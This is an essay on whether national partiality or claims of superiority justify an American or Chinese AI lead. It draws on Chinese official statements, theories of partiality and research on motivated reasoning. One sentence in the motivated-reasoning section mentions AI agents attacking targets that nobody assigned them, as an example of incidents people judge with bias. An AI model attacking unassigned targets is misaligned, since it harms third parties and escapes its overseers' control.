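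China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to stop anyone from using, such as the light from a lighthouse. A model that anyone can download comes fairly close, although running it takes chips and electricity. A model available only through a company's servers does not, because the company can shut users out. The premise is therefore strongest for China's open models, as long as they stay open. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS mentions media reports that China may restrict access to some of them.

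The 2025 plan also asks "leading countries in AI", in the plural, to help others with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. None of its 13 points calls for China to be ahead.

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization has its headquarters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO operates outside the United Nations system and that its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Brazil. The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* notes that no Western country joined.

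The agreement's stated aim is to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction for the benefit of all humanity". Xi had already used almost the same words at home. An article on the Marxism Research Network, in an unofficial translation, quotes him calling for self-reliance and for "China's AI" to develop in beneficial, safe and fair directions. The agreement uses the same adjectives but changes the beneficiary from one country to everyone. This could mean either that China wants for others what it wants for itself, or that it has written its domestic policy into an international agreement.

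"Mankind" can be as vague as "the free world". Xinhua, the state news agency, announced WAICO under the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), although only about 15% of the world's countries had signed. Those countries contain about three in ten of the world's people, more than half of them Chinese. Referring to "countries" also involves a choice about who should benefit. Xi wants AI to respect the uniqueness of different countries' cultures, and Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, applies this to Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own data, minority languages and traditional characters. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Beijing would presumably answer that Taiwan is not a country, in which case the principle protects Taiwanese culture only on Beijing's terms.

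Xi made the fullest recent statement of the universal case nine days after his speech to the scientists, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo performance. He opposed placing one country's security above that of others and warned against a "new historical injustice" to poorer countries. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and 30 countries the use of a Chinese weather-warning system. These premises support sharing AI widely but not a Chinese lead, which Xi did not ask for.

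In his November *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, Xi (2026) did present China's national plan as good for others, calling the new Five-Year Plan "a list of opportunities" for the region and the wider world. This is a mixed premise, much like the American one about exporting AI. Foreign companies may profit from China's growth, but the plan is meant to develop China, and an opportunity to trade with China is not in itself a reason to prefer that China lead. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) asked the region's leaders for "an open ecosystem for innovation" and the broad application of AI, again without mentioning who should be ahead.

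### Opposing American dominance without claiming a better Chinese lead

These official texts make the universal claim that dominance by one country would be bad, and they usually mean the United States. None of them states that the world would be better off if China led. In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning says that AI should not belong to major countries or be dominated by their rivalry. PBS quotes a blunter statement from a man named Chen at the Shanghai conference: "China will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology."

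Chinese officials rank AI shared among many countries above American dominance, but do not publicly compare Chinese dominance with either. Anthropic ranked an American lead above a Chinese one. A Kenyan could agree with both rankings, preferring shared AI to an American lead and an American lead to a Chinese one. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments because they compare different pairs of futures.

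If it is wrong for one country to control a technology that everyone needs, the world has as much reason to resist a Chinese monopoly as an American one. A country could lead without having a monopoly if it shared its technology. But to argue for a Chinese lead on that basis, Xi would have to assume that China would share more than the United States would. This is a superiority claim, and he comes close to it when he says that China is "always committed" to providing international public goods in AI. He does not say that the United States lacks this commitment, or that China would keep it once it was ahead.

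A reply to an American congressman shows how easily the two claims can be confused. In *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, Liang and Hu (2026) object to Brian Mast's description of the United States as the "superhero" of global AI and China as the "supervillain". Their title suggests that Mast has the villain wrong, but even if he does, it would not follow that China is the hero.

Writers less close to the foreign ministry make stronger claims. Another article on the Marxism Research Network credits "the socialist application of AI" with promoting "a new form of human civilization". This is close to a claim of superiority, but it is about a system, so it would favour any socialist country that used AI in the same way. State media make the claim about China more directly. Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era, the world looks to China* (2026) has the claim in its title,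 and Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* calls China's commitment to the world "also humanity's answer to the future". The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, says the "not-so-subtly implied message" of such coverage is that China's political system is superior. But praise for China's approach to governing AI does not show that the world would gain if China had the most capable AI. Xue and Chen's *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026) likewise uses "leading" for governance, which a country could lead with weaker models than its rival's.

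The foreign ministry had a good opportunity to make the comparison in September 2026, after Amodei warned about a Chinese advantage. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), the spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that confrontation and vicious competition served no one's interest and that everyone should develop AI "for good and for all". He did not say why a Chinese advantage would be safe. Xinhua also described Amodei's warning as being about American national security, although he had named both the United States and the world. Without the reference to the world, his argument looks purely national, and Guo's appeal to humanity appears to answer it.

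### All under heaven

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has a more developed universal theory. In *The Tianxia System* (2005) and later books, he revives the idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", from the Zhou dynasty, which began about 3,000 years ago. Zhao thinks modern international politics fails because its largest unit is the state, so states bargain for their own advantage and nobody represents the world as a whole. In a tianxia system, the world would be the basic political unit and would have "no outside", so no people could be permanent foreigners or enemies.

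Zhao adds a rule for judging changes, which he calls Confucian improvement. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Zhao's rule is stricter, because it requires that each party gain only if the others gain too. Under the invented payoffs used earlier for the break-even weight, replacing an American lead with a Chinese one raises the world total but cuts each American's benefit from 10 units to 2, so it fails his test. The reverse change also fails, because it cuts each Chinese person's benefit from 6 units to 1. The rule therefore does not favour a Chinese lead, and it would push both countries towards an arrangement in which each gains.

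William Callahan, in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), argues that tianxia would nonetheless serve Chinese primacy. He says it blurs the line between empire and globalism, and offers a new hegemony that updates imperial China's hierarchy for the twenty-first century. Some Chinese scholars are sceptical too. The historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that historical tianxia divided a civilised centre from barbarian edges, and that rulers enforced it with violence. Xu Jilin, another historian, wants to keep the idea but remove its centre and hierarchy.

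Zhao answers the charge that his theory requires Chinese rule by saying that tianxia belongs to the world and not to China, and that a future system would have to be open to all and voluntary. He also distinguishes tianxia from the Chinese empire, which in his account began when the Qin unified China in 221 BCE and the tianxia system ended. He draws a concept from the ancient system but does not propose restoring it. This is a fair answer, but it does less to show that a powerful China could not use the theory as cover, since a government can adopt his vocabulary without accepting his conditions. Tianxia also differs from China's official position, because the foreign ministry insists on national sovereignty in its documents, and Zhao regards national sovereignty as part of the problem.

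### Founders, dissenters and censorship

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave his reasons in a 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which the newsletter ChinaTalk translated. He thought that as China grew richer it should become a contributor to technology instead of a free rider, and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. He described publishing models openly as more a cultural act than a commercial one, which earns respect for those who give. The wish for China to stop following is partial, but the contribution itself is something a foreigner can welcome. Neither amounts to saying that the world would be better off with China ahead. (Anthropic made the same complaint about free riding two years later, against Chinese labs.)

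Di Dongsheng, an international relations scholar at Renmin University, is more openly strategic. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A foreign ministry spokesman would be unlikely to say this, because diplomatic pressure is hard to reconcile with equal rights and respect for sovereignty. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees a similar aim behind Xi's support for open models, which she calls an opportunity "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". If she is right, a Nigerian bank that adopts a free Chinese model could become dependent on China.

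Dissent from the party itself is much riskier. In a February 2020 essay that Geremie Barmé translated, the Tsinghua University law professor Xu Zhangrun accused Xi's government of "big data totalitarianism". Police detained him for several days that July, and the university dismissed him. His complaint would count directly against a claim that Chinese leadership in AI would benefit everyone, since "everyone" includes Chinese people.

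Bequelin writes that the authorities strictly control the media, academia and online speech, and that the constitution rules out challenging the party's leadership. A reader therefore cannot treat the shortage of published Chinese arguments against a Chinese lead as agreement, or assume that a professor who praises Xi's initiative in the *People's Daily* believes in it. Nor can a reader assume that most Chinese people secretly disagree. Many have seen their housing, health care and transport improve in their lifetimes, and Bequelin describes a distinctive national confidence in progress. The texts are good evidence of what the government wants different audiences to hear, and of promises to which others can hold it, but poor evidence of private opinion.

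### Where each side changes from national to universal terms

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | "The free world", "democracies" | "Mankind", "the Global South" |
| The rival's power | A danger to "the United States and the world" | A monopoly that obstructs all countries |
| The country's own growth | Exports of American AI bring growth at home and abroad | The Five-Year Plan is "a list of opportunities" for the world |
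| The premise left unstated | American influence would be gentler | China would share its lead more than the United States would |

American writers often make the change within a single text, sometimes within a sentence, and they say openly that they want to lead. Chinese officials more often make it between audiences, as Xi did between 8 and 17 July, and abroad they do not ask for a lead. Both sides have exceptions: Trump's remark about winning stayed national, and in Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026), Mao Ning went from China's "high-level self-reliance" to "the well-being of humanity" in one answer. It usually helps to check whom "we" refers to in each sentence of an American text, while for a Chinese text aimed at foreigners it is better to find what the same official told an audience at home.

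## What a right to favour one's own country can justify

Trump wants America to stay ahead because the winner wins, and Xi tells scientists that technology is the core of national competitiveness. Both are appealing to the interests of one country. This kind of appeal is strongest when the speaker doesn't also claim that the country has better values. An openly partial American doesn't have to show that America is freer or more careful than China, only that a country may put its own people first and that this permission covers an AI lead. The first claim has good defenders. Whether the second holds depends on how the country gets its lead and what it does with it.

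### Why compatriots might have a special claim

Most people think parents may favour their children, and most condemn people who favour their own race. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka asks which of the two national partiality resembles. His answer, as Jeremy Davis summarises it in *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War*, is that people who have done good or suffered evil together have a reason to favour one another, and that this reason grows with the amount of interaction and the amount of good. Two Americans in Maine and Oregon may never meet, but both have helped to pay for courts, schools and medical research, so they have some reason to favour each other, though a weaker one than spouses, who interact far more.

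Hurka's account supports American partiality about AI up to a point, since American taxpayers funded much of the early research. But Dutch and Taiwanese engineers helped to make the chips, so the account also gives Americans some reason to favour those engineers.

McMahan first rejects some popular justifications for national partiality. Strong feeling is not enough, because racists have strong feelings too. Resemblance is not enough either. He mentions experiments in which people were told that they belonged to a group who overestimate the number of dots flashed on a screen. This alone made them favour other overestimators, though nobody thinks that sharing this trait creates a moral bond.

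McMahan also denies that a nation's virtues justify its partiality. If Americans admire American traits only because American culture taught them to, their admiration is poor evidence that the traits are good. If the traits are good, they give everyone, including Chinese people, a reason to favour Americans, so the reason is no longer agent-relative. He concludes that a more admirable nation has no stronger reason for partiality than a less admirable one, provided neither is so bad that it forfeits the claim. An American who argues that Americans may put themselves first therefore does not strengthen that argument by adding that American values are better.

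McMahan keeps fair play and gratitude as grounds for national partiality. Compatriots benefit from one another's taxes, work and obedience to the law, and owe one another something in return. They also owe the nation for their language, culture and institutions, much as people can owe gratitude to unremarkable parents. This debt is to the nation rather than its government, so a Chinese engineer could owe China a great deal and the CCP very little. Obligations of fair play also don't match citizenship exactly. Americans owe something to a Chinese citizen who has worked and paid taxes in California for ten years, because she has contributed to American life.

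Miller (2005), in *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots*, thinks a group gives its members special duties if it is valuable in its own right, does not rest on injustice, and could not be the kind of group it is without those duties. Friendship is an easy case, since two people who owed each other nothing would hardly be friends. Miller argues that nations meet these conditions too, but that people still have duties to the rest of humanity, some much stricter than others. The strictest is the duty not to violate foreigners' basic rights oneself. In an example Davis quotes, Miller would not divert a runaway trolley away from a compatriot if it would then hit a foreigner. Duties to send aid leave more room for putting compatriots first.

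A common objection to all these views is that nobody chooses where to be born, so nationality is an arbitrary reason for treating people differently. *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* replies that "arbitrary" has two meanings. A feature can be arbitrary because it is a matter of luck, or because it ought to make no difference. Nationality is usually a matter of luck, but it does not follow that it ought to make no difference without a further principle about which features should count. Parents and children do not choose each other either, and few people call parental love arbitrary. McMahan accepts that point, but he is repelled by the idea that blood and birth should determine our deepest loyalties outside the family.

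### Dividing up duties owed to everyone

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, defends some national partiality on impartial grounds. He first points out that states have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens in several ways. A government may conscript its citizens and requisition their ships, but it may not usually do either to foreigners. It may dam a river or allow factory fumes when this harms its own people, but not when it harms people across a border. When Goodin was writing, American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million. He notes that if a reactor in Detroit had contaminated Canada, international law would not have let the cap limit what Canadians could recover.

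Goodin treats the law as only a rough guide to morality, but the pattern is still hard to explain if compatriots simply count for more, because the duty not to harm them should then be stronger too. The pattern is also directly relevant to an AI race. A government that accepts a higher risk of a disastrous accident to stay ahead may perhaps make that choice for its own citizens. If the accident could spread abroad, it is also choosing for Canadians, who never agreed to the risk and have no vote on it.

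Goodin explains the pattern by arguing that special duties are general duties assigned to particular people. Everyone ought to help a drowning swimmer, but hundreds of bathers rushing in would get in each other's way, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Hospitals assign each patient a particular doctor for similar reasons. On this view, the US government looks after Americans and the Kenyan government looks after Kenyans because people are better protected when each has a definite protector. Goodin rejects the alternative explanation that a nation is a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, since such a club would have to give full membership to every useful foreign worker and expel citizens too disabled to contribute.

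Unlike the other three accounts, Goodin's gives a Kenyan a reason to approve of American partiality, but only under certain conditions. A government may press its own citizens' claims hard only if everyone else also has a competent protector, just as a lawyer may fight for one client only if everyone has a lawyer. If some governments have too few resources to protect their citizens, other countries should help them or agree to divide responsibilities differently. Goodin thinks the present world falls so far short of this that putting compatriots first is often wrong, "perhaps ordinarily" so.

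A US lead could fit into this scheme if Kenya could still protect its people against AI-run fraud and cyberattacks, but a lead that left the Kenyan government unable to do so would destroy the scheme that entitles the US government to favour Americans.

McMahan thinks that accounts like this misunderstand special ties. Parents do not think that they look after their own children because it is administratively efficient, or that they could stop if someone designed a better system. That seems right about parents but less convincing about governments. A treasury official is an administrator, and she can quite naturally think of her special duty to Americans as a job that somebody gave her.

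### Which goods, and in which settings

Davis argues that compatriots, like colleagues, have reasons to favour one another only with respect to certain goods and only in certain settings. For compatriots, the goods are fairly broad, including safety, health and education, and the setting is the life they share through common institutions. He imagines a plane crash that strands travellers of many nationalities on an island with too few supplies. Two of them are compatriots, but he thinks this gives neither a special reason to feed the other. If a ship from their country's navy then arrives with room for only some of the survivors, its crew does have a reason to take compatriots first, because the navy is an institution that they and their compatriots maintain together, partly for this purpose. A fishing boat with a crew of the same nationality should choose whom to take by need.

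An AI company can resemble either boat. An American lab that defends the national power grid under a government contract is working through a shared institution, so its engineers have a reason to put Americans first. When the lab sells a medical model in forty countries, nationality matters about as little as it does on the fishing boat. Someone might object that the lab still depends on American roads and universities. Davis considers the same objection about the fishermen and replies that if every such link counted, the restriction on settings would exclude nothing.

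Outsiders can also make nationality relevant by attacking people because of it. Davis thinks that if terrorists attack a resort because its guests come from one country, those guests then have a reason to favour one another when they hand out aid. By the same reasoning, if hackers shut down hospitals because the hospitals are American, Americans have a reason for partiality that a random software failure would not give them.

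Davis uses these restrictions to answer an objection about war. Hurka holds that a father may throw a grenade to save his daughter from an attacker, even if it will also kill more than one bystander. He thinks that a nation at war may similarly give some preference to its own civilians over enemy civilians whom it will kill as a side effect. The philosopher David Lefkowitz replies that nobody may kill foreign bystanders to save one compatriot from an attacker in ordinary life, so nationality cannot justify such a preference in war either. Davis responds that the ordinary case falls outside the scope of national partiality, whereas war threatens the institutions that compatriots share, so the verdict on the ordinary case doesn't settle what is permissible in war. But he leaves open how much harm to foreigners partiality could justify in war, so his argument doesn't show that it could justify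 a large amount.

Applied to AI, the restriction separates aims that often appear in the same speech. American institutions exist partly to protect Americans from attack, but not to decide how Kenyan schools may use AI. A reason to favour Americans when protecting them from attack is therefore not a reason to favour them when deciding what Kenyan schools may do.

### Handing out benefits, defending and doing harm

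McMahan finds that even within a family, partiality justifies less the closer an act comes to causing harm. A parent may buy their child an expensive present even though the money would do more good elsewhere, and may save their own child rather than two strangers' children when they cannot save all three. But a parent may not kill an innocent child for organs that would save two of their own children. He expects tighter limits on partiality among compatriots, because their ties are weaker.

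The break-even weight can express the second judgement but not the third. A parent who saves their own child rather than two others must give their child's life at least twice the weight of a stranger's. But the transplant would save two lives and end one, so the sum favours it even at a weight of 1, and any extra weight for one's own children makes the sum favour it more. McMahan's prohibition limits what people may do to others, and no choice of weight will reproduce it. If a policy's benefits to Americans outweigh its harm to foreigners at a weight of 1.5, an American still has to ask whether it treats foreigners in a way the prohibition rules out.

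Nearly every account of partiality allows a benefit such as AI tutors to be funded in American schools before any abroad. Giving American patients first use of a drug that AI helped to discover is usually acceptable too, but there is a limit when foreigners' lives depend on it. According to Omnia's *Nationalism in Times of Crisis*, which describes a paper on partiality in emergencies, even philosophers who base partiality on the relation between compatriots accept that it must not violate foreigners' basic human rights. The paper's example of indefensible partiality is the first Trump administration's attempt to hoard remdesivir, a Covid-19 treatment.

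Refusing to sell advanced chips to China looks at first like withholding a benefit. Goodin treats withdrawing trade as something people are normally free to do unless they have promised otherwise. But when the United States presses a Dutch or Brazilian company to stop its own sales, it interferes in a trade between other people, which a right to keep one's own goods does not justify. The American government would need another argument, probably about defence.

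Some defence does no harm to people in other countries. If American engineers repair weaknesses in the power grid or train models to spot intruders, partiality easily justifies the work. It also justifies protecting American hospitals first when there are too few engineers to protect every country's hospitals.

Sabotaging a Chinese data centre could kill people who threaten nobody, for example if a hospital relied on the same computers. Hurka's view might allow such sabotage in response to a real attack, if the deaths were a side effect and not too numerous. Miller's remarks about the trolley suggest he would refuse to give American lives extra weight in that decision. Neither view supports sabotage that merely keeps American companies ahead in the market.

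### From favouring to ruling

A country with an overwhelming AI lead might be able to decide which models other countries could run and whom to cut off from them. It would then control, for as long as the lead lasted, which benefits outsiders got and which harms they suffered. Someone might try to justify this from partiality alone:

1. We may give our own interests extra weight.
2. It would serve our interests to set the rules on AI for everyone.
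3. So we may set the rules on AI for everyone.

The conclusion does not follow, because being allowed to pursue an interest does not mean being allowed to pursue it by any means. A mother may hire a tutor to help her daughter get the best mark in the class, but she may not take over the marking. Even if a country did nothing wrong in acquiring such power, that would not give anyone else a duty to obey it. Fair play and gratitude create obligations among people who have cooperated and benefited, so a Kenyan who had no part in American national life does not owe the United States obedience.

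It is also hard to favour one's own side while making rules for everyone. Davis discusses a police officer whose son is rightly accused of a serious crime. As a mother she has strong reasons to help him, but as an officer deciding whether to arrest him she has to put them aside. Whoever sets rules for the whole world takes on a similar role. A country that sets them while reserving the right to put itself first is like an officer who announces that she will go easy on her family. The partiality claim then gives Kenyans no reason to accept the rules and a fairly good reason to refuse them. To win them over, the country would have to set its partiality aside when it made the rules and show that Kenyans would do better under them than under the alternatives, which would mean arguing for the superiority claim.

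Goodin considers a similar case, raised by critics who pointed out that, on his view, a very poor country might do well to volunteer as a colony of a richer one. He answers that this would follow only if its people had no very strong interest in governing themselves, and if the colonial power protected and promoted their interests instead of exploiting them. A country that claims a right to favour its own people is telling others that it may not meet the second condition.

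Every nation can favour its own people at the same time, even if this sometimes brings them into conflict, but only one can set the rules for everyone. A claim to a right to set those rules must therefore mean either that one particular nation is entitled to rule, which is the view McMahan refused to discuss, or that each nation may try, in which case the others may resist.

People can be intensely partial to a group that does not compete for power. McMahan points out that families were once more like nations. Clans and landed dynasties held territory, traced their blood to ancient heroes and competed for power. In Western societies, families have mostly stopped doing this, and their members are as loyal to one another as ever. He hopes that nations can change in a similar way, though he admits he has no compelling answer to people who think political power is part of what a nation is.

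Some ways of influencing rules are much easier to defend. Governments negotiating a treaty on AI will all push for their own advantage, and the one with the best technology will probably get more of what it wants. An American model might become a technical standard simply because customers prefer it. Partiality can justify seeking this sort of influence as long as others can refuse and still manage reasonably well. The justification weakens as refusing does them more harm. If a Kenyan hospital had to accept American terms or lose the only diagnostic system it could run, its acceptance would hardly count as agreement.

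### Defence as a reason for a lead

The best reply is that a country may need a lead to defend itself, and that nobody has to justify self-defence to the person they fear. If one side's AI could disable the other's power grid and missiles before the other could respond, being behind would be very dangerous, and being level might not be safe either. An American president who waited for Beijing to agree that American defences were reasonable would be failing at the job. The president might also set some rules for everyone without wanting to rule, for example by insisting on inspections of any data centre large enough to build a dangerous model.

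Much of this reply is right. Partiality is easiest to justify in defence against attack, and a rival's refusal to consent does not by itself make a lead wrong. If the reply's factual assumptions were true, I would expect most defenders of national partiality to accept some kind of lead.

But Kenyans are not America's rivals, and are in much the same position as the bystanders in Hurka's grenade case. If a country imposes risks or rules on them to defend itself, it owes them a justification, including some reason to think the burden on them is not excessive. America's fear of China doesn't explain why Kenyans should bear a particular share of that burden.

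Justifying a lead by defence also limits what a country may do with it. Defence could justify inspecting data centres that might produce weapons, but not telling foreign companies what their chatbots may say about American politics or making foreign ministries buy American software. The permission would also end when the threat ended. Someone who wants a lead for defensive reasons should be able to describe the circumstances in which the country could safely give it up. If no circumstances would be enough, defence is probably not their only motive.

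China can claim the same right, and each country may then race for an AI lead without wronging the other. This position is coherent, but an American who holds it can't complain that China is doing something wrong merely by trying to catch up. Racing may also be unwise even if it is permissible. If an agreement that both sides could verify would make Americans safer than a lead would, an American who favours their own country should want the agreement.

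### What an openly partial argument must still show

An argument that relies only on a country's right to favour itself can leave out any comparison of values. Its defenders still have to show several things:

1. The lead would be good for compatriots once they count the risk of accidents and of a hostile response. They should say which compatriots would gain, since a lead could enrich shareholders and leave most workers worse off.
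2. The gains are ones that compatriots have a special reason to secure for one another, such as safety or health, and the plan pursues them through institutions that compatriots share.
3. Each part of the plan has a justification of the right kind. A reason for giving Americans a benefit first is not a reason for harming foreigners or controlling them.
4. The plan respects foreigners' basic rights, and its costs to third countries are not excessive, including the risk of accidents that cross borders.
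5. If the argument is about defence, neither equal capability nor better protection would be enough. Its defenders should say how large a lead defence requires, and what would end the need for it.
6. Other governments would still be able to protect their own people.
7. Foreigners whose help the plan needs would get something for it, such as payment, protection or a share in decisions.

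## How loyalty turns into a belief in national superiority

Someone can agree with Trump that whoever wins AI wins without thinking well of America. Most Americans who advocate a US lead also say it would be better for the world, and Chinese state media come close to saying the same about China. The people who make each claim are mostly citizens of the country it favours. One side could be right, but the result of an impartial comparison should not depend on the judge's nationality. It therefore matters whether loyalty can lead people to different conclusions without their noticing.

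Loyalty probably turns into a belief in national superiority through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence.

### From attachment to a verdict

People who love their country are proud of its achievements and ashamed of its crimes, so they want it to be good. For some of them, that includes being good for foreigners. The political theorist William Galston, in *In defense of a reasonable patriotism*, observes that many Americans and Europeans are prouder of their country because it is willing to defend universal principles. Such patriots want the superiority claim to be true, and would be disappointed to learn that America was strong but had no better values than other countries.

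Suppose an American engineer of this kind wants to know whether American or Chinese AI labs are more careful. She looks up failures at Chinese labs and soon finds that DeepSeek's model did poorly in the American government's test, but she doesn't think to search as hard for failures at home. She looks for commitments in an American lab's safety policy and for loopholes in a Chinese lab's. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich has suggested that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. When American AI agents attack targets that nobody gave them, she blames a technical mistake, but when Chinese agents do something similar, she blames the CCP.

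She ends up with a list of facts that favours America without ever deciding to be loyal. A Chinese engineer could do the same in reverse, starting from the American incidents and treating China's open models as generosity and America's closed ones as a bid for control.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and usually give up the conclusion if they can't. Wanting a conclusion to be true therefore has the most influence where the evidence is mixed, and the evidence about how two governments would use AI that does not yet exist is very mixed.

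Small adjustments to how someone weighs evidence can add up. Suppose the engineer starts with even odds and reads ten reports, five favourable to American labs and five unfavourable, each strong enough to double or halve the odds that American labs are more careful. A fair reader would end at even odds. The engineer gives the favourable reports full weight but finds some fault with each unfavourable one, so each of those divides her odds by 1.4 instead of 2. Her final odds are 2⁵ divided by 1.4⁵, or about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. A Chinese engineer who reads the same reports with the opposite bias ends at 14%. If both then read ten more reports, again evenly split, they reach 97% and 3%. The numbers are invented, but they show how more information can push two people further apart even when neither ignores a report or makes anything up.

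### National attachment in surveys and experiments

Studies of decision-making often find that beliefs polarise as knowledge and the stakes rise, although learning more should bring people together if they disagree about world events because they have different information. The political scientist Richard Herrmann sought to explain this divergence in *How Attachments to the Nation Shape Beliefs About the World* (2017), which reports a series of experiments within a national survey of Americans. How strongly people tied their identity to the United States was a primary driver of their beliefs about globalisation, other countries and politics in the Middle East. More attached people had more intense positive and negative emotions, which shaped how they interpreted events and led them to apply norms inconsistently. Herrmann writes that "people, in effect, rewrite reality around their favored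 course of action."

The inconsistent use of norms is the most important finding here, because two people may have good reasons to disagree about the facts, but someone who applies a rule to China and waives it for America needs a further reason. Experiments that swap the countries' names test for this inconsistency directly. The evidence on attachment is weaker. Researchers can randomly assign which story a person reads, but not how much that person loves America, and strongly attached Americans may also differ from others in age, party or choice of news. Everyone in the survey was American, so the results do not show whether Chinese citizens reason the same way.

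People can be attached to their country without believing it is superior. In *National Identity, Pride, and Chauvinism*, Huddy and Del Ponte (2019) treat the three attitudes in the title as different kinds of national attachment. They accept that national identity can hold a country together, but argue that its chauvinistic side makes people suspicious of outsiders.

Zaromb and colleagues looked for inflated national self-regard on a much larger scale. In *We Made History*, published in 2018, they put one question to 6,185 students in 35 countries, near the end of a long survey about world history: what contribution, from 0 to 100%, had the country they lived in made to world history? The average answer was 11% in Switzerland, 30% in the United States, 39% in Malaysia and 61% in Russia. The 35 national averages added up to 1,156%, although together they should not have exceeded 100%, even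 before counting the 160 or so other countries that Nick Chater mentions in The Conversation's *Who won the war?*

The total shows that the students overestimated, but not that they did so out of pride. Gahner, in *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys*, relates the result to survey respondents' general tendency to overestimate small proportions. If students credited any country they were asked about with 20% of world history, the total for 35 countries would be 700% even without favouritism. To separate pride from bad guessing, researchers need to know how outsiders would estimate the same country's share.

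The psychologist Henry Roediger and colleagues asked nearly 3,000 Americans how much their home state had contributed to American history, and the answers for the fifty states added up to 907%. People from other states gave much lower estimates than residents did, but these were still too high. So some of the excess comes from bad guessing, and some is specific to how people judge their home state. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State's Role in Building the Nation*, Roediger calls the result "a massive narcissistic bias".

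Narcissism may be the wrong word, since a person can overrate a group without being vain about it. Chater compares the national figures with everyday cases in which people each suspect that they do more than their fair share of the work. People see all of their own work but only some of everyone else's, and they likewise learn far more about their own country's past than about other countries'. Roediger and Jäggi, in *Nationalism as a Roadblock to a Transnational, Global World*, also place the 35-country study within research on overclaiming, which increases with group size. Vanity is not needed to explain that pattern, because each member of a larger group misses more of the others' contributions.

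A later study of the Second World War, also by Roediger and colleagues, shows how much these claims depend on what comes to mind. The researchers surveyed people in eight Allied and three Axis countries. According to Newser's *History Is Tainted by National Narcissism*, Germans claimed 64% of the Axis war effort for their own country, Japanese respondents 47% and Italians 29%, a total of 140%. The Allied total was about 300%. When asked to consider all eight Allied powers together, most people lowered their own country's share considerably. This reminder would probably have had less effect if the high figures came mainly from a need to feel superior.

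Russians still claimed 64% of the Allied effort after the reminder, and Roediger thinks they may be right, at least about the war in Europe. A flattering belief about one's own country can be true. Agreement among foreigners can also be misleading. PsyPost's *Study finds people overestimate their own country's contribution to World War II* (2019) reports that people in every country surveyed except Russia generally shared the American view of who won the war. Roediger was surprised that the Chinese did not share the Soviet view, given China's alliance with the Soviet Union after the war, and left the reason to future research. He notes that the Russian story is missing from almost all the films and novels that Americans know. If American films also shaped opinion abroad, people in many countries could have picked up a belief that flatters America without being loyal to it.

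In 2009 Agnieszka Golec de Zavala and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures collective narcissism in the stricter sense. It asks people whether their group deserves special treatment and whether others fail to recognise its importance. This combines belief in the group's greatness with resentment, which an estimate of a country's share of world history does not capture. Scientific American's *Which Countries Are the Stars of World History?* describes research in which people who presume their nation is superior can come to want to dominate other countries. It compares national narcissism with the individual kind, which predicts aggression in people who feel threatened or unadmired. Someone who thinks the world owes their country a leading role is more likely to support taking that role by force than a student who thinks Malaysia made 39% of world history, who may just be bad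 at percentages.

### Keller's charge of bad faith

The philosopher Simon Keller argues that this sort of bias is part of patriotism itself. *Against patriotism* (Keller, 2009) opens with an example from his own support for Geelong, an Australian football team. When the umpire makes a controversial decision against Geelong, Keller quickly concludes that the umpire is wrong, even though the umpire is standing next to the players and Keller is far away in the stands. If he has to admit that a bad decision went against the other team, he still points out that Geelong was due one in its favor.

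The psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril measured this effect in their 1954 paper *They Saw a Game*. They showed about fifty students from each of two American universities, Dartmouth and Princeton, the same film of a rough football match between the two schools. The Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 infractions by Dartmouth's team, while the Dartmouth students counted 4.3. Both groups counted about the same number of infractions by Princeton's team.

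A football supporter can laugh at himself afterwards and remain a supporter. Keller (2005), in *Patriotism as bad faith*, thinks a patriot cannot. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, his argument has roughly these steps:

1. A patriot endorses her country. She thinks it has real merits, which an unbiased look at its record would confirm.
2. She is not loyal because of those merits, though. If a neighbouring country turned out to have more of them, she would not transfer her loyalty to it.
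3. She therefore has a motive to find merits in her own country whether or not the evidence supports them, and she judges it differently from other countries.
4. She cannot admit this motive and remain a patriot, because she would then have to stop regarding her beliefs as the result of an unbiased look.
5. So she hides the source of her beliefs from herself, which is bad faith.

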